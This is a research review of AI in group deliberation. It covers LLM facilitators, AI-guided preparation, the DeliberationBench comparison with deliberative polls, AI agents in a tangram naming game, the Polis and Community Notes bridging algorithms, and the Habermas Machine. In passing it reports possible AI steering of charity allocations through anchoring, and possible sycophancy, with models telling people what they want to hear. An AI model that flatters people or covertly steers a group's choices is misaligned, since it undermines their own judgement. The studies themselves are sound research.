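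The first experiment, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini under the same brief instructions. Every discussion had a facilitator. The second experiment, with 675 people, used only Gemini. Each group held discussions with the summarising facilitator, with the principles-based facilitator and with no facilitator, in random order.

Facilitation did not significantly improve consensus. The researchers scored agreement from 0 to 100 using Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic. In the second experiment, discussion raised the average score by 31.8 points with the summarising facilitator, 26.4 with the principles-based one and 28.9 with no facilitator, differences that could easily be due to chance.

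The task left little room for improvement, because at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in perfect agreement and the payment rule gave people a reason to agree whether or not an AI was present. It is also unclear whether more agreement would have been better. The principles-based facilitator's most frequent move was to question agreement that came too easily, which might lower the score while making the discussion more careful.

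Participants still preferred having a facilitator. Those who favoured the summarising version mostly liked the structure it gave, and those who favoured the principles-based version mostly liked its questions. In both groups, the next most common reason was that it included everyone. People who cared more about how the money was divided were less likely to prefer having no facilitator. Many of those who did prefer having none said that their group already agreed or that the AI interrupted the flow.

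In the first experiment too, preferences poorly predicted results. Participants liked Gemini and GPT-5 mini better than Haiku, but agreement rose by an average of 27.9 points with Haiku and 17.3 with GPT-5 mini. With only 68 groups, that difference may be due to chance. Haiku also wrote by far the least. Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote more than 500 words per five-minute chat, about five times as many as the three participants combined.

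### Feeling included and being included

The transcripts do not show the more equal participation that people praised. Parisi and colleagues measured inequality by the variance in how many messages each group member sent. It was 2.22 with no facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising one and 2.14 with the principles-based one, so participation was about as unequal with an AI as without one. Groups also sent slightly fewer messages of their own when an AI was present, 14 per discussion instead of 15. Parisi and colleagues call this mismatch between people's impressions and the transcripts an "illusion of inclusion".

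The evidence for an illusion is weaker than the phrase suggests. When participants rated each discussion straight afterwards, they felt no more heard with a facilitator (an average of 4.4 out of 5 with either version) than without one (4.5). Satisfaction was 4.5 in all three conditions. The praise for inclusiveness came later, from people explaining why they had chosen a facilitator as their favourite.

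Counting messages also misses part of inclusion, because participants can gain influence without taking more turns. A shy participant might send one message, see the facilitator restate it accurately, and watch the others change their minds. To detect this, researchers would have to trace whose suggestions ended up in the final split, which Parisi and colleagues recommend measuring in future. For now, a convener's report that participants found the AI inclusive is evidence only that they liked it.

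### How a summary might move money

The total amount of agreement barely changed, but participants divided the money somewhat differently. They gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one, than with no facilitator. Three charities shared each round's sum, so the average share was about 33 points, and a 5.5-point drop is roughly a sixth of that.

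Parisi and colleagues suggest that the cause was repetition. Suppose one person opens by proposing 60% for the first charity, 40% for the second and nothing for the third, while the other two have a more even split in mind. A facilitator following its instructions might write that the only proposal so far is 60/40/0 and ask what the others think. The group has now seen an unusual split twice, the second time from an apparently neutral source, and starts to adjust from those numbers. Psychologists call a number that pulls later judgements towards it an anchor. The facilitator could have this effect without favouring any charity or suggesting any numbers of its own.

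This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it by reading transcripts. They did not test it, for example by comparing summaries that repeated the numbers with summaries that gave only people's reasons. Repetition alone also does not explain why this charity lost money. Outlying proposals can be high or low, so repeating them would lower a charity's share only if most of the outliers gave it little.

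The steering analysis was exploratory, because Parisi and colleagues had planned the size of the experiment around consensus and looked at individual charities afterwards. With nine charities and two facilitators there were 18 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant by chance. The result for the Global Fund for Women is stronger than that, with a reported probability below 0.1% of arising by chance. But the responses of people who have just talked to each other are not independent, and a test that assumes they are will make a result look more certain than it is. The experiment is worth repeating with the charity named in advance.

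If this finding holds up, the usual ways of evaluating a facilitator would miss the effect, because the groups agreed as much as before and were equally satisfied. The people the charity helps lost out, and they were not in the chat. It isn't clear that a human would have done better, since human facilitators also repeat what people say and the experiments did not include any. But a human facilitator's habits affect a few groups, whereas the same model could bring the same habit to thousands.

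### More facts, same decisions

The charity task had no correct answer, so it could not show whether facilitation leads to better decisions. Alsobay and colleagues at Microsoft Research used a task that had one. They put 1,475 people into 281 groups, most with five members, and asked each group to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, but each member saw only some of them. With one point added for each good fact and one subtracted for each bad fact, Eldoron scored 6 and its rival Myloria scored 2. The researchers distributed the facts so that Myloria looked best to each member. A group could discover that Eldoron was better only by pooling what its members knew.

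The groups had ten minutes to talk. Some had no help, some saw a single message encouraging everyone to share information, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o as a facilitator, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. The human facilitators were recruits with no special training. Both kinds of facilitator had instructions to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of pros and cons.

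Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about 2.9 more facts than groups with no help, and about 2.5 more than those with a human facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the AI's groups, compared with 39% of groups without help. One likely reason is that the AI called on people by name more often. On average, 68% of its messages addressed a particular member, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

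That may also explain why participation broadened here and not in the charity experiments. These groups were larger, so staying silent was easier, and the AI had explicit instructions to draw everyone out. The two studies also measured different things. Every member of a group can contribute even if one person sends most of the messages.

The extra information did not lead to better choices. Eldoron won in 23% of the groups with an AI facilitator, 30% of those with a human and 31% of those with no help, and these figures are too close to tell apart. In 63% of the groups with an AI facilitator, the facts people mentioned favoured Eldoron, so at least 40% of the AI's groups mentioned facts that favoured Eldoron but chose something else. Across all the groups, decisions followed the facts about Myloria, which everyone had liked at the start, much more closely than the facts about Eldoron. An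 AI that is good at collecting contributions may therefore do little to change how people weigh them. To help with that, it would have to challenge the group's favourite, which would make it harder to regard as neutral.

### Preparing people before they talk

AI can also help before the discussion by talking with each person alone while they are still forming their views. Unlike a facilitator, it takes no part in the discussion itself. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring work from people on Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

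Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. It had instructions to stay neutral and not push anyone to change their mind. Others answered similar questions in writing without a chatbot, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

Groups that had used the chatbot later had better discussions, as measured by an index of how well people justified their claims, respected counterarguments and looked for common ground. About 62% of them scored above the median for the video groups (50% would mean no effect). The writing exercise produced no detectable improvement, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did. The chatbot's benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the outset.

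One weakness is that the AI model that ran the chatbot, Gemma 4, also did the scoring. People may pick up a model's way of arguing during a seven-minute chat, and the model might then give them higher scores for it. Li and colleagues found good agreement when they compared Gemma 4's scores with those of a second AI and with human judgements of 108 messages. Having people rate all the discussions would settle whether this bias affected the results.

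Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the chatbot had influenced people's opinions. During the preparation stage, 30% of those who used it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, the average size and direction of the change were almost the same in every condition. They conclude that the chatbot brought forward changes of mind that would have happened anyway and did not systematically steer people. That seems reasonable for these three policies, but the effect in the charity experiments was concentrated in particular charities, so a tool that appears neutral on three topics could still push opinions in one direction on another.

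Everyone in a group received the same preparation, which would rarely happen in a public process. If preparation were optional, the people with the most time and interest would probably be the ones to do it. They would arrive with better arguments, which could widen the advantage they already have. A convener can reduce this risk by making preparation part of the paid session.

### Comparing an AI's influence with a deliberative poll

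People often change their minds for good reasons, so an AI's influence on opinion is not harmful in itself. But judging whether that influence is acceptable requires a standard that does not depend on which policies one favours. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using deliberative polls. These give people balanced information and a chance to hear from opponents, so there is some reason to think the resulting changes of opinion are well founded. If talking to an AI moves opinion in the same direction, that is some evidence that the AI's influence is acceptable.

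The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four earlier American polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbot behaviour. They recruited 4,088 people and assigned each to one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed one of the poll topics one to one with their model, and the others chatted with it about travel.

Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with an AI. The association was statistically significant for both the general political questions and those about chatbots, and it was absent among people who talked about travel. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the shifts were equally large or that people changed their minds for the same reasons. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the shifts after talking to an AI could also differ from those in a poll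 because the AI had better information.

The polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the AI conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too ready to tell people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. Another possibility is that people moderate their views partly because they meet someone who disagrees with them. In that case, private conversations with an AI could prepare people for a group discussion but would be a poor replacement for one.

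The six models came from six companies, yet they had very similar effects on opinion. No company's product stood out as a source of bias, which is good news, but a convener might do little to correct a shared bias by switching models.

### When AI agents join the group

AI agents can also join a group as ordinary members rather than facilitators. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with a game in which 24 players all saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of simple geometric shapes. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired players at random, and each player wrote a one-sentence description of the figure without seeing their partner's. Players earned more when the two descriptions were similar. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not which ones or how many. Over time, groups tended to settle on a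 common way of describing the figure.

| AI agents among the 24 players | Strength of final consensus, compared with humans only |
|---|---|
| 3 (12.5%) | 8.0% stronger |
| 8 (33.3%) | 23.1% weaker |
| 12 (50%) | 14.5% weaker |
| 18 (75%) | about 4% stronger |

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern by who adapted to whom. When there were only a few agents, they mostly adopted the humans' descriptions and helped spread them. With eight or twelve agents, two styles competed and neither took over completely. With eighteen, the humans adapted to the agents. All-human or mostly human groups tended to describe the figure as something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit, while groups dominated by agents listed triangles and squares. People in the agent-dominated group also agreed less with the final description, even though they had helped write it.

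The agents' influence on vocabulary grew faster than their numbers. Chen and colleagues report that when agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 60.7% of the final words. This figure adjusts for the size of each side, so 50% would mean that agents and humans had equal influence per head. At 60.7%, each agent used the lasting words roughly one and a half times as often as each human did while those words were first spreading. The agents' unadjusted share was probably nearer 44%, still well above a third.

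These results are less certain than the exact percentages suggest. Judging by the number of participants, the researchers ran only one group for each mix of humans and agents, and a single group can settle on an unusual description by chance. The results also depended heavily on the model. When Chen and colleagues replaced the eight agents with a weaker version of the same model, the loss of consensus disappeared, and the final consensus was slightly stronger than in the humans-only group. The human players were recruited from Chinese universities and wrote in English, presumably a second language for most of them, which may have made them more willing to borrow an agent's wording.

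The task also limits how far the results apply to politics. No description of a tangram harms anyone, and the players earned money for matching each other, so they had less reason to hold out for their own version than a tenant arguing about rent control would. Political groups also have leaders, loyalties and histories, whereas these players met at random. The results therefore don't establish that a citizens' assembly is safe with one AI member in eight and unsafe with one in three.

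The experiment is more informative about language. Before people can argue about a policy, they need words for the problem, and at that stage they may care more about understanding each other than about whose words they use. Agents built on the same model start with similar phrasing and keep to it, which gives them an advantage over people who each start with different phrasing. A group that discusses "housing supply" could think of different solutions than one that discusses "families who can't pay the rent." Nobody has yet shown that AI agents have this effect in a real political discussion, but a convener who lets them in should at least tell participants which members are AI. Participants could then apply the same caution as players in the tangram game, who were generally less willing to adopt a description when they thought an AI had written it.

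## Mapping agreement from votes on comments

Participants in a Polis conversation write short comments and vote on other people's, and the software uses the votes to work out where they agree and differ. They never talk to one another, so nobody can interrupt or take up most of the time, and thousands of people can take part. The Uber case in Taiwan made Polis famous, and conveners have since used it for purposes as different as a civic assembly in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and Austria's national climate assembly. The largest of the 119 conversations that Gelauff (2026) analysed in *It Takes Three to Converse* drew more than 33,000 people, who voted on what a new German left-wing movement should stand for.

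### From votes to groups

The convener writes a prompt and usually adds some comments so that the first participants have something to vote on. The software shows each participant one comment at a time, and the participant agrees, disagrees or passes. Participants can also submit new comments of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to comments.

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software puts votes into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each comment. The software enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most of the table is usually empty, because few people vote on everything. The software fills each gap with the average vote on that comment. If three people have agreed with a comment and one has disagreed, everyone who hasn't seen it gets +0.5. People who have voted on fewer than seven comments are generally left out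 of the analysis.

Polis then uses principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions along which people's votes differ most, and keeps the top two. These form a flat map on which people who voted alike sit close together. The axes do not stand for any particular comment, as the University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation* explains. Finally, Polis uses k-means clustering to divide the people on the map into groups, so that each person is near the centre of their group. It tries every number of groups from two to five and picks the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups.

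In the Uber conversation, the first direction separated the company's supporters from its opponents and accounted for 22% of the variation in votes. The second mostly reflected attitudes to regulation and accounted for 6.2%. The map made the main division easy to see but left out more than 70% of the variation. Small and colleagues count close to 2,000 participants, of whom 1,238 remained in the analysis. Other accounts give 4,500 participants.

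### Which comments people see

Since most people stop before they have seen every comment, the order matters. Polis chooses the next comment at random but gives some comments much better odds than others. The odds depend on a priority score:

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

Here a is roughly the share of voters who agreed, p is roughly the share who passed, N is the number of votes so far, and E measures how strongly the comment separates people on the map. The last factor is 9 for a comment with no votes and falls towards 1 as votes come in, so new comments get an early chance.

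The formula strongly favours comments that people agree with. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a comment everyone supported has 121 times the priority of one everyone opposed, if E is the same for both. After 30 votes the ratio is 961. If the first ten voters all belong to the majority, a comment that matters to a minority could lose priority before many people in that minority see it. Of the comments with at least ten votes from people other than their author, 82% drew more agreement than disagreement. The routing may explain some of that, though people may also prefer to write comments that others will like. Gelauff suggests investigating this using the period between March 2025 and July 2026, when a software bug made comments' odds of being shown roughly equal.

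Conveners can remove comments or require approval before anyone sees them. In the Uber conversation, moderators cut nearly 200 comments to 98, dropping those that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. Conveners rejected about 45% of some 37,000 participant comments across the conversations Gelauff could classify, but a few large conversations dominate that figure. The median rejection rate was 14% in conversations where participants could vote on nearly everything and 30% in more open-ended ones. Polis does not tell people what happened to their comments.

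Rejected comments that had collected at least ten votes drew more passes than comparable ones, but not significantly more disagreement. This suggests that conveners were mainly removing comments that participants found confusing or irrelevant, rather than ones they opposed. The comparison excludes comments that conveners rejected before anyone could vote. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis relies on benevolent moderators.

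### Scoring agreement across groups

To find common ground, Polis first estimates how likely the members of each group are to agree with a comment:

agreement rate = (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 prevent a handful of votes from producing a rate of 0% or 100%. If nobody in a group has voted on a comment, its rate there is 0.5. The group-informed consensus score multiplies the rates for all the groups:

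score = rate in group 1 × rate in group 2 × …

Suppose there are two groups, one with 100 people and one with 20, and everyone votes on two comments.

| | Agree in group of 100 | Agree in group of 20 | Total support | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment one | 90 | 10 | 83% | 91/102 × 11/22 ≈ 0.45 |
| Comment two | 70 | 16 | 72% | 71/102 × 17/22 ≈ 0.54 |

Comment two ranks higher although fewer people support it. This approach, which researchers call "bridging", ranks content by its support across groups that usually disagree rather than by total support.

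The formula resembles the Nash rule, but it multiplies over groups instead of people. The group of 20 therefore counts as much as the group of 100. If each group's influence matched its size, comment one would win. Equal weight stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it could also give extra influence to a few dozen organised people who vote alike and so form their own group.

### Missing votes and unstable groups

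In a conversation with the median number of participants (332), comments (128) and votes (10,449) in Gelauff's data, about three-quarters of the vote table would be empty. Filling the gaps with averages pulls people who voted on few comments towards the centre of the map. Polis corrects for this by moving them outwards again, but Small and colleagues describe the correction as somewhat ad hoc. It works best when the comments people have seen are typical of the rest, but the routing makes them atypical.

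Participation is also uneven. In their first session, a tenth of participants cast at most one vote, while another tenth cast 136 or more. At least a quarter cast six or fewer, which was too few for most of them to be included in the analysis unless they returned. Only 8.5% of all participants are known to have returned. About 16% wrote a comment. People who arrive early and don't come back never see the later comments.

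Offering fewer comments would fill more of the table. In conversations that participants could realistically finish, the median participant voted on 93% of the comments available, compared with 15% in open-ended conversations. But keeping the list short usually means that the convener decides which comments to include, so getting more complete data can give the convener more control.

The groups Polis reports depend partly on the order in which votes arrive, because it starts from its previous grouping each time it receives new votes. Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes in 112 conversations and got a different number of groups in 42 of them, usually more. He does not claim that his numbers are better. Polis also never looks for fewer than two groups, so a report of two "camps" is weak evidence that a community is divided.

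A different grouping can change which comments rank highest. Suppose Polis had split the 100 people in the example into two groups of 50, based on their votes on other topics, and added the other 20 people to one of those groups. If each comment's supporters and opponents among the 100 were divided evenly between the two groups, comment one would score about 0.69 and comment two 0.50. The ranking would reverse even though nobody had changed a vote. Conveners could guard against this by recalculating the scores with several groupings and trusting only the comments that score well in most of them.

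### The Community Notes model

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, applies bridging without sorting people into groups. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). As Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, the system models each rating as a sum:

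rating ≈ μ + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The first term, μ, is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful. The software estimates all the terms from past ratings. No one specifies what the viewpoints mean, but they usually correspond to the political left and right. X's basic rule is to show a note publicly if its helpfulness exceeds 0.40 and its viewpoint is not too extreme.

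The model in effect plots raters' ratings against their viewpoints and fits a straight line through the points. The line's height at the middle viewpoint largely determines the note's helpfulness score. Suppose 90 raters at +0.5 call a note helpful (1) and 10 raters at −0.5 call it unhelpful (0). The line rises from 0 to 1, so its height in the middle is 0.5. The height would be the same if 10 raters at +0.5 had liked the note and 90 at −0.5 had not. A note that 80% of each side found helpful would have a height of 0.8, even though its total support is lower than the first note's 90%. The full model also subtracts raters' general generosity and gives more cautious scores to notes with few ratings.

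### Speed and coverage

Notes seem to work when people see them. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) studied about 238,000 chains of reposts and found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average, but warned that notes may come too late for the stage when posts spread fastest. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while the average half-life of a post's reposts is 6.25 hours.

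Most notes never appear. Truong and colleagues report that only 8.3% of the notes submitted up to January 2025 reached helpful status. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 88% of notes on health topics never collected enough votes to be classified as helpful or unhelpful.

In September 2025, X began letting AI programs propose notes, while human contributors continued to rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes shown each day had grown by 86% a year later. X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. Miller and colleagues work for X, and a before-and-after comparison can't prove that AI caused all of the growth. But 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no human-written proposal, so the AI writers probably did extend coverage to more posts.

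Human raters have not kept up with the growing number of notes. Arora and colleagues found that between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, submitted notes rose by 59% and ratings per note fell by 35%. The company's writer saves ratings by skipping posts that seem unlikely to get a helpful note and by deleting its own notes when early ratings are poor. But this may lead it away from the most divisive posts, because notes on those are the least likely to win approval from both sides.

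Arora and colleagues propose reusing notes that raters have already approved. Of 340 claims with notes on X, 140 also appeared on Bluesky, and almost half of the matching posts were made after a helpful note existed. Their automatic matching was right about 73% of the time, which is too unreliable to attach corrections to strangers' posts without a human check.

### Resistance to coordinated voting

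Bridging is harder to cheat than a simple vote count, because many ratings from one side are not enough. In *Gaming Consensus*, a study partly by X's own staff, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) used historical data to estimate that a coordinated group could still fake agreement between opposing viewpoints and, with fewer than ten ratings, push up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold.

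This estimate covers only the core model. X also looks for suspicious patterns of ratings. In addition, a bad note that becomes visible attracts more raters, who may vote it down again. In response to the research, X added a safeguard that recalculates a note's score using only ratings it has solicited from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, the note does not appear. Attackers would need many more accounts, because they could not choose which accounts X would ask for ratings.

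Blocking a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings and found that bad-faith raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted when they made up between 5% and 20% of raters. When about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, even without coordinating, the system stopped publishing helpful notes altogether. Real attackers may be less consistent and easier to spot than simulated ones.

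In the same simulations, the algorithm wrongly withheld 1.3% of the helpful notes when every rater rated every note. With a realistic number of ratings, it withheld more than 40%, even though every rater was honest. The notes in the second test also varied more in quality, so the missing ratings probably explain most of the difference, but perhaps not all of it.

### Does bridging serve the whole community?

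The main argument for bridging is that it rewards people for finding something their opponents can accept. Plurality's *Augmented Deliberation* contrasts this with social media feeds that favour like-minded content. In the Uber conversation, the comment most typical of the anti-Uber camp called for shutting the service down immediately, yet both camps wanted drivers to have liability insurance. The insurance comment was also among those with the most agreement overall, so it would have ranked near the top in a simple count of support. Bridging matters more when one camp is much larger and can fill the top of such a count with its own demands.

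Other comments with wide support in that conversation were much vaguer. One was that the government should regulate transport fairly and not protect vested interests. A taxi driver and an Uber driver could each read this as a criticism of the other. Support also depended heavily on wording. Anti-Uber participants rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Bridging does not always select bland comments, as the insurance example shows, but its score does not penalize vagueness. A convener can reduce the problem by asking for specific proposals and putting the popular ones to another vote with their costs stated.

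A more serious objection is that bridging can let a small group block a change that the community needs. Suppose 95 of 100 people in one group want to end a subsidy, but only 1 of the 20 people who receive it agrees. The proposal has 80% support but a consensus score of about 0.09, while a comment that half of each group supports would score 0.25. The formula would also protect 20 tenants whose neighbours wanted to demolish their homes, because it does not distinguish between the two cases. When a proposal fails, the existing rules stay in place, so requiring broad agreement favours whoever benefits from those rules.

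Community Notes provides some evidence that this happens. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reviews research suggesting that accurate notes are less likely to reach helpful status on more polarising topics, such as national elections. The risk is lower with Polis because it only ranks comments, and a convener can still read and act on the divisive ones. Bridging is therefore easier to defend as a way to find promising proposals than as a test every proposal must pass.

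Bridging also protects only the minorities that the software detects. The ten riverside residents in the earlier example might vote like their neighbours on schools, parking and taxes, and differ only on flooding. Polis maps people by all their votes, so it would probably scatter these residents among the larger groups. A comment that ignored the floods could then score well in every group. Lowering the minimum number of votes or allowing more groups would not reliably fix this, because the residents share little apart from the issue that matters most to them. Conveners who know that a policy affects a particular neighbourhood could report its votes separately.

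Even a perfect map would show how people voted but not why. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) considers whether language models could help by analysing the comments themselves. The choice of summary also affects whether people feel represented. In a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, cited by Gelauff, a nationally representative sample of participants felt better represented by a summary that a social choice algorithm selected than by the one from Polis.

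## Writing one statement for the whole group

A Polis conversation ends with a ranked list of short comments, and someone still has to turn them into a position the group could adopt. Language models can write dozens of versions of that position in seconds. It is harder to choose between versions that all sound reasonable but favour different people.

### Choosing a draft with a welfare function

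DeepMind built an early system for writing group statements, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). Groups of four or five people in the United Kingdom wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to renationalise the railways. The language model Chinchilla turned each group's opinions into 16 draft statements. A reward model, trained on earlier participants' ratings, then used each person's written opinion to predict how strongly they would agree with each draft. The software combined these predictions using a social welfare function and selected the draft with the highest score.

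More than 70% of the time, groups preferred these statements to ones from a version of Chinchilla without the extra training. Participants also preferred their favourite AI draft to their favourite opinion from another member 65% of the time, although members had not written their opinions to win agreement. To check that the model was doing more than writing agreeable text, the researchers left one or two members' opinions out of some drafts without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the result about half a point less on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same.

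Bakker and colleagues then compared three welfare functions: the utilitarian sum, the Nash product and the maximin rule. The choice made no reliable difference. Drafts that the software selected to please the least satisfied member pleased that person no more than the utilitarian drafts did, and did slightly worse in one comparison.

In the town with three plans, the same formulas picked three different winners because the plans treated people very differently. Here, one model wrote all 16 drafts from the same few opinions, and a draft with high average agreement usually suited the least satisfied member too. In about half of the main evaluation's rounds, everyone was on the same side from the start. The result is therefore weak evidence about groups with deep conflicts, but it suggests that a welfare function can't achieve much when the drafts are all alike.

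### How the Habermas Machine works

The developers named their next system after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a leading theorist of deliberation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure that takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion, typically about 65 words long.
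2. The drafting model writes 16 candidate statements.
3. The reward model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, and the Schulze method picks a winner. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 to produce a shortlist.
4. Participants rank the shortlisted statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's winner.
5. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to draft and select a new shortlist.
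6. Participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the best revised statement and the earlier winner.

Participants never talk to one another. Professional mediators use a similar technique, the caucus, in which they meet each side privately before proposing a settlement.

The procedure holds two elections, a simulated one among the drafts and a real one among the survivors. When the developers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, the simulated election, which predicts people's rankings and combines them, raised endorsement more than any other part. This is compatible with the earlier result on welfare functions, because selecting drafts by predicted preferences can help a great deal even if the exact formula for combining the predictions makes little difference.

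### The Schulze method

The Schulze method compares every pair of statements by counting how many people rank one above the other. A statement that beats every rival wins, but sometimes no statement does. Suppose seven people rank three drafts about speed limits. "Schools" would lower the limits only near schools, "Enforcement" would keep the limits and enforce them better, and "Everywhere" would lower them on all roads.

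| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Schools | Enforcement | Everywhere |
| 2 | Enforcement | Everywhere | Schools |
| 2 | Everywhere | Schools | Enforcement |

Schools beats Enforcement by 5 to 2, Enforcement beats Everywhere by 5 to 2, and Everywhere beats Schools by 4 to 3, which forms a cycle of the kind that concerned Arrow.

To break the cycle, the method compares chains of victories, giving each chain the strength of its weakest link. Everywhere beats Schools directly with a strength of 4. But Schools beats Enforcement with 5 votes, and Enforcement beats Everywhere with 5, so the chain from Schools to Everywhere has a strength of 5 and Schools ranks above Everywhere. Schools also ranks above Enforcement, because its direct victory has a strength of 5 and Enforcement's only chain back, through Everywhere, has a strength of 4. Schools therefore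 wins, and the method sets aside the narrowest result, Everywhere's victory over Schools.

The developers chose the Schulze method partly because it handles near-duplicates, which a language model produces in large numbers. If the drafting model added a slightly reworded copy of Schools, its three supporters could split between the two versions, and Schools could lose its lead in a count of first places. Under Schulze, one of the two still wins as long as everyone ranks the copy next to the original.

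The method gives no special protection to minorities. If three people in a group of five rank a draft first, it wins, even if the other two rank it last. Any protection has to come from what the drafts contain and from the round of critiques.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, in groups of up to five. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44% of the time, with no round of critiques for either.

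The AI's lead over amateurs was modest. Its statements were also about a fifth longer, and people tended to like longer statements. They still agreed more with the AI's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or at including the minority view.

Critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the system drafted some of the statements without using them. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

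The process also left groups slightly less divided. The majority's margin over the minority grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average increase is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change, so seeing other views was not enough to produce it. But those participants neither talked nor wrote critiques, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI works better than conversation. An exploratory analysis also found similar convergence in the rounds where a human mediator's statement had beaten the AI's. The benefit may therefore come from private mediation in general, in which case the AI's main advantage is that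 it takes seconds rather than the minutes a human needs.

Most of these participants came from an online recruitment site. To test the system on a more representative group, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and considered nine questions, without the expert evidence that a full assembly would hear. Endorsement was about as high as before, and division fell by a similar amount.

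Opinions across these groups moved in the same direction on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. To find out whether the AI caused these shifts, the researchers tested whether groups that received more favourable statements shifted further, and found no reliable link. This is somewhat reassuring, but if the statements leaned the same way in every group, comparing groups would be unlikely to reveal their influence.

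### How much weight minorities received

The researchers also estimated how much each statement reflected the minority's opinions. They used software that converts text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". They then gave each statement a weight based on its position relative to the two sides, with 0 meaning the majority's position and 1 meaning the minority's.

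Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. Their weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques, probably because the first statement mostly satisfied the majority, so the minority had more to object to, and the revision took those objections into account.

This is good evidence that the system did not simply write down what most people wanted, but weaker evidence that it was fair, because the line records only how far a text leans for or against a proposal. A vague sentence halfway between two camps would count as a balanced compromise. As with bridging, the extra weight also goes to any minority that objects, regardless of how much it stands to lose. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. In groups that disagreed at the start, the majority grew in about 30% of rounds and the minority grew in 20%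 to 26%.

### Fairness at each step

In their January 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues liken the reward model's predictions to votes in a simulated election, and point out that the election could be unfair because the model may predict some people's votes badly. Language models can be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and people who struggle to explain their views give the model less information. The training data also included few people over 65. The system performed about as well with the representative sample as with the others, but an average over 200 people can hide poor predictions for a small subgroup.

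Participants correct some of these errors when they rank the drafts themselves, but they can rank only the drafts that survive the simulated election. To catch the rest, Tessler and colleagues suggest letting people see and correct the predictions made for them, and having the system ask a clarifying question when it is unsure. They also recommend training on data from a wider range of people. Specialised training helped the original system, whose small, dated reward model outperformed a much newer general-purpose model that was given only instructions.

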